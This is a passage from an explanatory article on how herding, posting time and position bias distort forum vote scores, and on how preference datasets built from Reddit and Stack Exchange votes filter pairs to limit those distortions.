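- $L$ is the answer's length relative to the other answers, and $\nu$ is the effect of length.
- $D$ is the answer's rank, with 1 at the top, and $\beta$ is the effect of rank on the vote. The factor $1/(1+D)$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, so the step from first to second place makes the largest difference.

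In an invented example, two answers have equal quality ($q = 0$), $\lambda = \beta = 1$, and length has no effect. The first answer has one lucky upvote and rank 1, so $R = 1$ and the sum in the brackets is 1.5. The second has no votes and rank 2. Assuming $R = 0.5$ for an answer without votes, its sum is about 0.83. The upvote probabilities are about 82% for the first answer and 70% for the second.

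Now suppose 60 people vote on the first answer and 30 on the second, because fewer readers reach it. At those fixed rates, the net scores are about 38 and 12. If both answers had an upvote probability of 70%, the scores would be about 24 and 12, so the first answer would score twice as high only because twice as many people voted on it. The equation describes only people who voted, so it leaves out the part of position bias that comes from readers never reaching a lower answer.

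The example holds $R$ fixed, but every new vote changes it. If the share updates, it moves toward the value where it equals the upvote probability, about 78% for the answer at rank 1 and 75% for the one at rank 2. The net scores would then be near 34 and 15. If both answers had the same rank, they would approach the same share, whichever got the first vote. With these coefficients, the lucky upvote has a lasting effect because it put its answer at rank 1.

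A stronger response to earlier votes could preserve the lead even without an advantage in position. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so when $\lambda$ is below 4, an answer's share of upvotes can settle at only one value. When $\lambda$ is above 4, there can be two such values. With $\lambda = 6$ and the other terms adding up to −3, two equally good answers at the same rank could settle near 93% and 7% upvotes.

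However, forums mostly show a net score, and a lead in net score doesn't shrink when later votes dilute an early vote. The share $R$ may therefore understate how long readers keep seeing evidence of an early lead.

The same example shows how much the ranking rule matters to a late answer. Suppose the top answer gets twice as many voters as the one below, and 78% of the top answer's voters upvote it. For every person who votes on the lower answer, the top answer gains about 1.13 net votes. The lower answer can gain at most 1, so in score order it falls further behind even if all its voters upvote it. It would stay behind under Trending too, because the top answer also collects recent votes faster. But under Reddit's "best" order, six straight upvotes would move it ahead.

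### Separating position from visible scores

Dev and colleagues tried to measure the two influences separately on English, Math and Super User, using Stack Exchange's records up to September 2017. For each question, they found when its answers had received a given percentage of their total votes, from 5% to 30%. They recorded each answer's score and position at that moment and counted the votes it received afterwards.

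Since good answers tend to have higher early scores and better positions, the researchers used the time an answer took to arrive and its place in the order of arrival as outside causes. They first predicted each answer's early score and position from these two facts and the author's reputation. Then they estimated how later votes depended on the predictions. An ordinary regression made early votes look about twice as influential as this method did, but it made position look less influential:

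| Site | Effect of position, ordinary regression | Effect of position, instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Math | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 0.84 | 1.21 |

These figures use the first 5% of votes. An ordinary regression probably understates the effect of position because it attributes some of the effects of both quality and rank to the early score. Both the position effects and the early-vote effects were smaller when the researchers counted more of the votes as early. The two kinds of effect are on different scales, so the figures can't show whether position or the visible score matters more.

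This method can in principle separate social influence from position, although Liu and colleagues argue that it cannot. Two outside causes can identify two effects if they change score and position in different proportions. But both causes describe how early an answer arrived, and position depends directly on score, so the separation depends on a fairly narrow difference between the causes. With only two causes for two effects, there is also no extra cause with which to test the result.

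Popularity is another problem, because a question that many people see may get answers sooner and also bring those answers more votes for years. For this reason, the researchers refused to use early activity on the question as an outside cause, but the only other factors they controlled for in this model were the site and the author's reputation.

In the paper's worked example, position 1 is the top, so a positive position effect would mean that answers lower on the page gained more votes. The researchers interpret the effect as a benefit of being higher, so they presumably reversed the scale in the regression. Their evidence that position matters is useful, but these weaknesses make the exact effect sizes uncertain.

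An early lead can also help an author in other threads. Stack Exchange turns votes into reputation points and badges, which appear beside everything the author posts. To estimate how these affect votes on later answers, Dev and colleagues compared authors who had previously answered popular questions with authors who had answered less popular ones, since answers to popular questions earn more reputation. They found that reputation points had only a small effect but badges had a significant one. Gold badges had two to three times the effect of silver or bronze ones, and about twice as much effect on the English site as on the Math site. These estimates depend on better authors not seeking out popular questions, which some may well do.

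### Differences between communities

Liu and colleagues fitted their equation to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, using votes up to October 2022. They kept only questions with at least five answers besides the accepted one. They also dropped votes cast on an answer after it was accepted, because the site had changed its display of accepted answers several times.

They then placed each community on a map with two measures. Sensitivity to position is the coefficient $\beta$. For conformity, they took each vote, divided the modelled probability of voting with the existing majority by the probability of voting against it, and averaged over all votes:

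$$H = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_i(\text{with the majority})}{P_i(\text{against the majority})}\right)^{1/n}$$

Mathematical communities such as MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, and the statistics site scored high on conformity. The researchers describe them as less influenced by trends, and describe computing communities such as Ask Ubuntu as especially responsive to trending answers. The "meta" sites, where users discuss how their communities should work, scored low on both conformity and sensitivity to trends. The politics and philosophy sites had low conformity but high sensitivity to popular discussions.

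The probabilities in $H$ depend partly on the answer's quality, so the measure rises whenever voters agree, for whatever reason. A higher score for mathematics therefore doesn't show that mathematicians herd more than people who argue about politics. Suppose voters on a mathematics site ignore earlier votes and 90% of them upvote a correct proof. Once upvotes are in the majority, the site's conformity is 9. A political site whose voters also ignore earlier votes but split 60 to 40 would score 1.5. Liu and colleagues attribute the result for mathematics to the exact and provable nature of its content, which could produce agreement without any herding. The coefficient $\lambda$ would be a better basis for comparison, because it measures the response to earlier votes after allowing for estimated quality.

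Other evidence counts against treating mathematics sites as unusually prone to herding. Dev and colleagues estimate that early votes had no more influence on Math than on English, and less than on Super User. The 2013 experiment found herding on political comments, where Liu and colleagues' measure is low, although the experiment took place on a different kind of site.

The two studies agree more closely on the effect of position. Dev and colleagues estimated that this effect was about two and a half times as large on Super User as on Math, and Liu and colleagues also found that computing communities respond more to popular answers than mathematical communities do. Readers with a computer problem may try the first answer and leave if it works, while readers checking a proof have more reason to compare several. Stack Overflow's user research similarly found that experienced users read many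 answers to find one that works, while others may be more likely to take the top or accepted answer.

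## How far the final score still reflects quality

Early votes can change two answers' scores without changing their order. A preference pair's label flips only if the weaker answer ends up with the higher score.

The "stronger" answer here is the one that independent voters would prefer if they saw all the answers but no votes. They might still prefer a funny comment to a correct one, but that problem would exist without herding.

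### Eight copies of one music market

A forum thread happens only once, so nobody can check how it would have ended with different first votes. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this larger group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

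The independent group's downloads served as the measure of quality. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so large differences between their results had to come from early choices affecting later ones.

The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In the first, every participant saw the songs in a different random order, so popular songs had no advantage in position. In the second, the eight worlds listed songs from most to least downloaded, much as a forum does.

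To measure inequality, let $m_i$ be song $i$'s share of all downloads in a world with $S$ songs. The Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets every download. A song's unpredictability is the difference between its shares in two worlds, averaged across all pairs of worlds. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another has a difference of 4 percentage points for that pair.

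In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was less predictable. Chance alone would make the worlds differ somewhat, because each world in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per song. To allow for this, the researchers randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did.

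Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but sorting the list also introduced position bias. The share of female participants also rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share. A preference pair depends only on rank, so a hit that doubles its lead in one world creates no labelling error.

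### False counts and the return of better songs

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a later version of the market with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they reversed the download counts shown to people in two worlds. The most popular song moved to the bottom of the list with the lowest count, the least popular took its place at the top, and the songs in between swapped in the same way. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

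However, the better songs began to recover. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the 24 pairs of songs whose download counts had been swapped. The swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of them. In all 20, the better song's share of the pair's downloads then grew, and in most it got more new downloads than the worse one. Even the song that had fallen from first place to last got more downloads than its replacement among the second half of participants, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

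These results are compatible with self-fulfilling popularity. A false count can give a song more downloads than it deserves but still fewer than a better song. However, total downloads lagged behind the change in listeners' choices because they included downloads from before the recovery. Old votes can make a forum score lag in the same way.

Van de Rijt also reanalyzed the 2006 experiments, which showed people the true download counts. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated the rank correlation between the songs' order in each half and their order in the independent group. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The benchmark is the correlation for a similar number of downloads by people who saw no counts.

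| | Earlier half, average of eight worlds | Later half, average of eight worlds | Benchmark for later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order on the page | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most downloaded first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When the songs were in random order, later participants ranked them almost as well as independent listeners did. When popular songs were at the top, the worlds improved but did not catch up, and in one the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. This suggests ranking by popularity slows the recovery of better songs, although the two experiments also had different participants.

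Salganik and colleagues found that inequality and unpredictability stayed fairly constant as more people took part. This is consistent with a better ranking in the later half, since both measures use market shares and a good song can overtake a worse one while the differences in share remain large.

### When a lead shrinks

Van de Rijt explains the recovery by noting that an option's share of all choices grows only if the next people choose it at a higher rate than its current share. Suppose 95% of early participants chose option A, although only 15% of people would choose it independently. If seeing the counts moves later participants halfway from 15% to 95%, 55% of them choose A. That is a large social influence effect, but 55% is below 95%, so A's share falls. Once the second group is as large as the first, A's share is 75%, and the next group sees a smaller majority.

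In experiments, social influence has often been far too weak to maintain a false lead. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, participants matched the lengths of lines after hearing other people's answers. They repeated an obviously wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone before them had given it, but only 9% when one person had dissented. In a field experiment closer to forum voting, researchers gave new product reviews four positive ratings. Those reviews then attracted only 1.19 times as many positive ratings from other users as reviews that had received none.

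Van de Rijt tested whether correction would be complete by asking several thousand paid workers to choose between paired items such as wallpaper designs, pieces of music and environmental ideas. Without popularity information, between 31% and 41% chose the weaker option in each pair. Another group saw false starting counts that gave the weaker option about 93% of earlier choices. The first hundred people in this group split roughly evenly, and later participants increasingly chose the better option, which finished ahead in all seven pairs.

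Correcting a large false lead takes many voters. In the experiment, a typical false lead was about 110 choices. If 60% of people choose the better option and 40% the weaker one, the better option gains one choice on the weaker one for every five people, so it needs about 550 people to catch up. On a forum, about five voters would erase a one-vote lead on average, but few answers attract enough votes to make the outcome reliable. Even without herding, nine independent voters with the same 60–40 preference would pick the weaker option 27% of the time.

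Limiting which options people see can stop the correction altogether. In another version of the experiment, each participant could choose only between the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the program recorded it automatically. The weaker option stayed ahead in two of the seven pairs.

The arithmetic shows why the change mattered. If A has a share $x$ of earlier choices, the next participant gets to choose between both options with probability $2x(1-x)$. If a fraction $p$ of those participants choose A, the probability that the next recorded choice is A equals

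$$x^2 + 2x(1-x)p$$

This is larger than $x$ whenever $p$ is above one half. With full exposure, an option that holds 93% of past choices needs more than 93% of the next ones to increase its share, but when exposure follows popularity, it only needs to be chosen by a majority of the people who see both options.

Forums fall somewhere between these conditions, since readers can scroll down to a low-ranked answer but many won't. Van de Rijt argues that herding alone is usually too weak to keep inferior products and ideas successful, and attributes most of their lasting success to restrictions on what people encounter.

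### When the weaker option stays ahead

If two options are nearly equal in quality, a modest response to the majority can keep the weaker one ahead even when everyone sees both. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, look at what happens when an option goes from just behind to just ahead. They call the resulting jump in its probability of being chosen the marginal majority effect, $M$. They compare it with $d$, the difference between the two options' probabilities when they are tied. Just after the weaker option takes the lead, the probability that the next person chooses it is

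$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{M-d}{2}$$

Suppose 45% of people choose the weaker option when the counts are tied, so the gap between the two options, $d$, is 0.10. If a slight lead raises the weaker option's share by 10 percentage points, 55% choose it once it is ahead, and it can keep its majority. If only 35% would choose it at a tie, $d$ is 0.30, and the same increase brings it to just 45%, so its lead disappears.

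The researchers tested this rule on 57 questions from three earlier experiments, including van de Rijt's. The weaker option finished ahead in at least one trial for 27 of the 28 questions where $M$ was larger than $d$, but for only 5 of the 29 where it was not. The rule also explains why van de Rijt saw no lasting false leads under full exposure. His participants did respond to bare majorities on some questions, but the difference in appeal on those questions was even larger.

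Many of the lasting false leads came from an experiment in which participants learned only which political party supported a statement more, so a narrow majority looked the same as an overwhelming one. Forum readers usually see the actual scores, but if the forum sorts by score, a one-point lead is still enough to place an answer higher on the page.

More voters don't necessarily correct the ranking, since votes that merely follow earlier ones add little evidence. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), a study of voting in online community governance, points out that such deference can still be efficient because it avoids repeating work others have done.

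Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that even an unlimited number of raters can settle on the wrong order. In their model, each person's rating is a weighted average of their own opinion $r$ and the visible average, with weight $\lambda$ on the visible average. When $\lambda$ does not depend on the visible average, the long-run average is

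$$R^* = \mu - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda,r)}{1-E[\lambda]}$$

where $\mu$ is the average independent opinion. If people who like an item are no more easily influenced than people who dislike it, the covariance is zero and the ratings recover from a false start. Otherwise the error is permanent.

Suppose half of an answer's readers would independently rate it 0.9 and the other half 0.3, for an average of 0.6. The critics ignore the visible average, while the admirers give it a weight of 0.6 and their own opinion a weight of 0.4. The long-run rating is then about 0.47, which puts the answer behind one that everyone would independently rate 0.5. This is a theoretical result about average ratings, not evidence that forum voters behave this way.

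### Quality and popularity on Reddit and Hacker News

Real forums offer no independent group for comparison, so researchers have to estimate what it would have chosen. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded votes and positions on five subreddits and Hacker News, a technology news site, every ten minutes over two weeks in 2014. He modelled the expected number of votes on a post in each interval as

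$$\exp(q_i + p_j + \beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age} + \beta_{\text{score}}\log S)$$

Here $q_i$ is the effect of the post's quality, $p_j$ is the effect of its position on the page, and $S$ is its current score. Stoddard could estimate these effects separately because he observed the same post at several positions and scores. He then estimated the score each post would have earned if posts had appeared in random order with their scores hidden. For Reddit, he also accounted for the balance of upvotes and downvotes.

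The model was first tested on the music market. Fitted only to data from the worlds with visible download counts, it explained 80% of the variation in downloads between songs in the independent group. On the two news sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 for Reddit's world news forum to 0.80 for Hacker News. Mediocre posts rarely became top posts, and good ones rarely ended with low scores.

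Those correlations may be somewhat too high, because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that determined the scores, so a burst of lucky votes could raise both the estimate and the score. The correlations also leave out posts that hardly anyone saw. Users submitted about 5,000 stories to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached its main ranking, and Stoddard's final data covered 750. He describes popularity as a two-stage process in which many posts disappear whatever their quality, and the rest then compete, with results that reflect quality fairly well.

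The strength of social influence is also uncertain. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment with a Reddit-style feed that showed upvote and comment counts to only some participants. It found no significant effect of the counts on which posts people selected or how they perceived them. The estimated effect was a 14% increase in the odds of selection, but the interval ran from a 23% decrease to a 63% increase, so a sizeable effect remains possible. Selecting a post to read also differs from voting on it.

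### Can visible votes help a crowd?

When people have too many options to examine, other people's earlier choices can help them find good ones. Van de Rijt suggests this happened in the music market. Early participants sampled a few of the 48 songs and often missed the best ones, while later participants used download counts to decide what to try.

In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) tested whether voters choose better explanations when they can see earlier votes. They created short online courses in programming and art, each with five lessons. Ten paid workers per course wrote explanations, and groups of 25 others voted on them. In each course, three groups saw the explanations sorted by votes, with the counts visible, and one group saw them in random order without counts. New learners then studied each group's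 two highest-ranked explanations for every lesson.

Learners reported greater improvement with explanations chosen by groups with visible votes than with those chosen by independent voting. Their test scores were also higher on average, but not significantly. Professors graded the independently chosen explanations slightly higher, but this difference was not significant either.

Celis and colleagues expected herding to help voters find good explanations more efficiently. Votes were more unequal in the groups that could see vote counts, which is some evidence of herding, but the difference was significant only in the art course. The researchers say the mechanism remains unclear and suggest that voters may also have corrected one another or chosen explanations that worked well together.

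A general benefit is hard to establish from this design because each course had only one independent voting group, so all the learners in that condition read explanations chosen by the same 25 people. Testing more learners measures more precisely how useful those explanations were, but doesn't show how well another independent group would have chosen. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that every effect of visible votes makes the final ranking worse.

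### Close pairs and distant pairs

The accuracy of training labels depends on how often the better of two answers has the higher score. Stoddard's correlations give a rough estimate if quality and score, after suitable rescaling, follow a joint normal distribution. The gaps below are in standard deviations of quality, and the percentages are the chance that the better post scores higher.

| Quality gap | World news on Reddit | Hacker News |
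|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 68% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 98% |
| 3 | 92% | More than 99% |

These are illustrations for news posts, and they include ordinary chance as well as herding and position bias. Answers in a discussion thread may behave differently, but the pattern matches the music market, where the best and worst songs roughly kept their ranks and those in the middle moved around. A score is therefore much better at separating a very good answer from a very bad one than at ranking two decent answers.

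Low scores are also less reliable than high ones. An answer with hundreds of upvotes has at least appealed to many readers, while one with only a vote or two may be a good answer that hardly anyone saw.

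## Preference datasets built from forum votes

Close scores make unreliable labels, so anyone who turns votes into preference pairs has to decide how large a score gap to require. They also have to decide which answers to leave out and whether to account for posting time. The main datasets differ on all three choices.

### Anthropic's vote-trained models of 2021

Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. They made another 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that removed suspected vandalism, labelling the edited version of each passage as better than the earlier one.

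For Stack Exchange, they first converted each answer's votes into a coarser score:

$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

Here $u$ is the answer's votes, and $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with negative votes got a score of −1. The researchers then sampled two answers with different scores from each question.

Rounding the scores removes some pairs with close vote counts. An answer that was not accepted scores 3 if it has 5 to 10 votes and 4 if it has 11 to 21. The replies about freelance work, with 11 and 8 votes, would therefore form a pair, but replies with 10 and 8 would not. Rounding removes fewer close pairs when answers have few votes, because an answer with one vote still scores higher than an answer with none. Acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling an answer's votes, whereas the WorldPM project counts it as one extra vote.

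The researchers compared pairs of Reddit comment chains that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They don't mention requiring a minimum vote margin or adjusting for posting time. They removed deleted comments and bots, and used only subreddits that they believed had the best data. These ranged from AskHistorians to Showerthoughts, a forum for amusing passing thoughts.

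Training on these pairs helped most when later human labels were scarce. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, this extra training clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models gained less. The tests included ranking summaries, completing passages and judging ethical scenarios, so the benefit carried over to tasks quite unlike forum voting.

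The researchers got better results, however, when they replaced each vote-ranked pair with two new comparisons. The winning answer tagged "good" had to rank above the same answer tagged "bad", and the losing answer tagged "bad" had to rank above the same answer tagged "good". This improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

Their explanation is that a model may have to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks text differently. To test this, they trained models on a scrambled version of an arbitrary ranking of 676 two-letter symbols, then on the ranking itself. More scrambling made the first stage less useful, and with enough of it, models learned the ranking more slowly than if they had skipped that stage. Badly distorted votes could do similar harm, although herding, unlike the scrambling, does not distort rankings at random.

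Reddit votes were also a poor starting point on their own. Training on these preferences helped when there were very few fine-tuning examples, but with more examples, models that had skipped this step did better. It worked well only when the model also learned to predict the text of the better comment. The researchers suspected that a model trained on preferences alone picks up trivial features such as length.

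### Stanford's Reddit pairs

Anthropic did not publish its Reddit data. Stanford's SHP dataset, which has 385,563 comment pairs from 18 subreddits, let outsiders do this kind of training. It keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later.

The written selection criteria reverse this rule by requiring the preferred comment to be posted "no later than" the other one. The documentation's introduction, the raspberry example and the data field for the delay between comments all place the preferred comment second. The field allows a delay of zero, so two comments posted in the same second can also form a pair.

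The other criteria favour popular material. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for similar ones, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Posts needed a score of at least 10, and comments needed a score of at least 2 (at least one more upvote than downvotes). The researchers excluded edited posts, adult content, and comments by moderators, deleted users or the post's author.

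As a result, even the "rejected" comments are ones that voters liked on balance. A reward model trained only on these pairs learns to choose between acceptable comments and gets no examples of comments with negative scores. Stanford's researchers warn against using the data to reduce harmful output, because they did not design it to include toxic text.

More than half of the pairs come from subreddits for engineering, cooking and baking and from changemyview, a debating forum. Less than 1% come from AskHistorians, which the researchers single out because it expects answers to cite sources. A subreddit for questions about fictional worlds supplies nine times as many pairs as AskHistorians.

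A single thread can also contribute many pairs. The researchers collected up to 50 comments per post, which could in theory give 1,225 pairs. If a lucky early vote lifts one comment above several others, that vote can affect several labels.

To limit this, they advise developers to use no more than five pairs per post and to consider requiring the winner to have at least twice the loser's score. In a test on the cooking forum, a model trained on this smaller selection predicted the labels of new pairs more accurately, at least where the winner had less than 3.5 times the loser's score. Accuracy here means agreement with the votes, so predicting the effects of herding would also raise a model's measured accuracy.

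The ratio of two scores is a rough guide to how reliable a label is. The raspberry pair barely qualifies, since 340 is 2.05 times 166. A pair with scores of 4 and 2 also qualifies, although only two votes separate them. Scores of 300 and 166 would fail, although a gap of 134 votes would be much stronger evidence than a gap of two if people had voted independently.

The published fields include both comments' scores, their posting times to the second, the delay between them and the ratio of their scores. They also include an upvote ratio, but only for the post. Comment scores start at 1, so a score of 340 could mean 339 upvotes and no downvotes, or 439 upvotes and 100 downvotes, and the data don't show which.

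The Stanford researchers cite Stoddard for their warning about herding and add that it is unclear whether herding changes a person's preference permanently or only for a moment.

### Pairs from Stack Exchange

Stanford NLP later released *SHP-2*, a larger collection of between 1 million and 10 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Stack Exchange questions must have a score of at least 5, while answers can have any score except zero. The researchers kept answers with negative scores because they expected most to be inaccurate rather than toxic, which makes them useful examples of what to avoid.

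In one pair, an anonymous reviewer of a scientific paper asks what to say if the author later guesses the reviewer's identity. One answer says it is fine to admit it. Another, posted over six hours later, tells how the physicist Howard Robertson anonymously reviewed a paper by Einstein and later seems to have talked him out of an error in it. The second answer received 5 votes and the first received 2, so the pair would pass a filter that requires the preferred answer to have at least twice the other's score.

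The data include links to the original Stack Exchange answers. Stack Exchange also publishes dated vote records, so researchers could use these links to reconstruct much of an answer's voting history. Reddit does not publish comparable records.

Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* is larger still, with 10 million to 100 million rows. Each row pairs a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one, with at most 10 pairs per question. The documentation mentions no minimum rating gap between the two answers and no control for posting time or length.

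Hugging Face also published a guide to training on these pairs, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*. It uses 100,000 pairs to train a reward model based on Meta's LLaMA and holds out another 50,000 for evaluation. The training code applies the Bradley–Terry loss.

The documentation for the resulting model, Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, says its purpose is to show that a model can write answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated more highly. It tells users to check answers against other sources and notes that many Stack Overflow users are white or European men aged 25 to 34, but it does not mention herding. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.datasets._stack_exchange_paired* provides a ready-made loader for the same pairs, which developers can use with a few lines of code.

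### Preferences of particular communities

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced ComPRed, a dataset meant to preserve disagreements between communities. It has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Each pair includes its subreddit, because readers of a liberal forum and a conservative one may vote differently on the same answer. Just over half the pairs come from the gender and sexuality group.

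ComPRed requires two filters that Stanford only recommends. The preferred comment must have at least twice the other's upvotes, and each thread contributes at most five pairs. ComPRed also uses the timestamp rule, and Kumar and colleagues drop pairs in which one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other. A comment of 20 sentences can still be paired with one of 5.

Another filter removes comments that contain web addresses. This may exclude some of the best-sourced answers, particularly from AskHistorians, where readers expect citations. Stanford's researchers instead removed the address from each link and kept the link text.

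To check whether the community matters, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name. Without it, the models predicted 63.3% to 66.1% of the labels correctly, depending on the topic. Including the name raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, with the largest gains in gender and history.

They then trained language models directly on the pairs and asked annotators which responses would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. The annotators chose the model that was given the subreddit 46.5% of the time and the one that wasn't 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. This is evidence that the model learned local tastes, but it does not show that its answers were more accurate or useful.

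Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each subreddit as having a single preference, because Reddit does not publish individual votes. They also warn that training on a community's preferences could reinforce its stereotypes and exclude members who disagree with the majority.

### How the datasets compare

| Dataset | Size | Minimum score | Margin rule | Control for posting time | Control for length | Vote trajectories released |
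|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues: Stack Exchange | 5.8 million training pairs | None stated | Different rounded scores | None stated | None stated | None described |
| Askell and colleagues: Reddit | 1.1 million training pairs | None stated | More upvotes | None stated | None stated | No, data unpublished |
| Stanford: SHP | 385,563 pairs | Post 10, comment 2 | Higher score; twice the score advised | Timestamp rule | None | No |
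| Stanford NLP: SHP-2 | 1–10 million pairs | Reddit as in SHP; Stack Exchange question 5, answer not 0 | Higher score | Timestamp rule | None stated | No |
| Hugging Face: StackExchange Paired | 10–100 million rows | None stated | Higher rating | None stated | None stated | No |
| Kumar and colleagues: ComPRed | 1.37 million training pairs | None stated | At least twice the upvotes | Timestamp rule | At most five times as many sentences | No |

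### Votes in recent research

Researchers were still training on forum votes in 2026. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model from Tsinghua University and Tencent that writes a critique of two responses before choosing one. Of its 60,000 training pairs, 6,000 come from LitBench, which takes its labels from votes on Reddit stories. The rest cover areas such as mathematics, code and safety.

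The model scores 0 if it chooses the response labeled worse. If it chooses the one labeled better, it scores 1 point plus up to half a point for the quality of its critique. A poor argument for the more popular story therefore scores higher than a thoughtful argument for the less popular one.

When all eight critiques of a pair disagree with the label, the model revises one of them using a checklist, and the training procedure keeps the revision only if it now agrees with the label. This helps the model learn from difficult cases when the label is right, but if an early vote put the wrong story ahead, it trains the model to justify the mistake. LitBench is also one of the seven tests of the finished model, so a better score there could partly reflect better prediction of distorted votes.

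A similar problem affects *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which trains models on four subreddits from Stanford's dataset and evaluates them with SteamSHP, a reward model that Stanford trained partly on the same dataset. The larger version of SteamSHP picks the response labelled as preferred in 72.8% of test pairs. If the trained models and SteamSHP learn the same accidental patterns in the votes, the evaluation will count those patterns as improvements.

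*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) combines Stanford's pairs from the forum ExplainLikeImFive with Stack Exchange answers, and uses both as evidence of which human-written responses people prefer. It filters responses by length and formatting without using their scores, and excludes Stack Exchange posts that are mostly code.

Some researchers label each text by its own score instead of comparing pairs. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) does this with stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, counting a score of 10 or more as a success. Successful stories were originally 1.30 times as long as the others, so the researchers balanced the two groups by length, which brought the ratio close to 1. They also found that many low-scoring "stories" were moderator notices that a post had been removed. Had they missed this, a model could have learned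 to recognize the notices instead of bad writing.

Whether a story passes a fixed threshold depends heavily on traffic, since a mediocre story in a busy thread may reach 10 points more easily than a good one in a quiet thread. For prompts with several stories, the researchers calculate that knowing the prompt removes 48% of the uncertainty about a story's label. Much of this may be a statistical artefact, because the standard calculation would give about 50% if each prompt had two stories with labels assigned by coin flips. Comparing stories within a thread avoids differences in traffic between threads, though the stories may still have had different exposure.

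### What AI companies disclose

Major developers have trained preference models on forum votes, including Anthropic in a 2021 paper and the Qwen team in its WorldPM project. Meta also listed Stack Exchange and Stanford's dataset among the open data it used for the reward models behind Llama 2, released in 2023. These examples do not show how much votes contribute to the leading models of 2026. Lambert notes that even the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown.

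Legal access to Reddit's data has become harder. Stanford's researchers collected the original dataset under Reddit's API terms, without a separate agreement. By July 2023, when they updated the documentation for SHP-2, those terms prohibited training machine-learning models on users' posts without permission from the rightsholders. ComPRed uses an archive from April 2023, which Kumar and colleagues call the last licensed public Reddit dataset. Stack Exchange content has a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse with attribution if adaptations carry the same licence.

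Companies can also pay for access. In 2024, Reddit and Stack Overflow each announced agreements with Google and OpenAI. A developer might want forum content for ordinary language-model training or to answer search queries, without using votes as labels. It is also unclear from the announcements whether the buyers receive the dates of individual votes, which they would need in order to see how a Reddit comment gained its lead.

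## Using posting times to remove the early advantage

Stanford's two datasets and ComPRed use posting times to account for the head start that early comments get. They keep a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later.

### Why a late winner is better evidence

Suppose one comment appears at noon and another at one o'clock, and by evening the later one has more points. The noon comment had an extra hour to collect votes, so time on the page can't explain the later comment's lead. If the noon comment had won, its lead could have come from better content or from the extra hour.

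For this reason, Stanford's researchers argue that scores alone, which are all that Facebook's earlier ELI5 dataset provides, are not enough to infer preferences.

Earlier answers win more often. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compares 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. The earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3% of the pairs, and the longer answer did in only 52.9%. The timestamp rule would keep about a third of these pairs.

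Requiring a wide gap in scores does not remove the earlier answer's advantage. When the two scores differed by at least 5, the earlier answer scored higher 76.4% of the time. A wide gap is less likely than a narrow one to result from a few chance votes, but it is more likely to favour the earlier answer.

These figures don't show how much of the early answers' success is undeserved. People who know a subject well may also answer faster, in which case some early answers win because they are better.

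### A worked example

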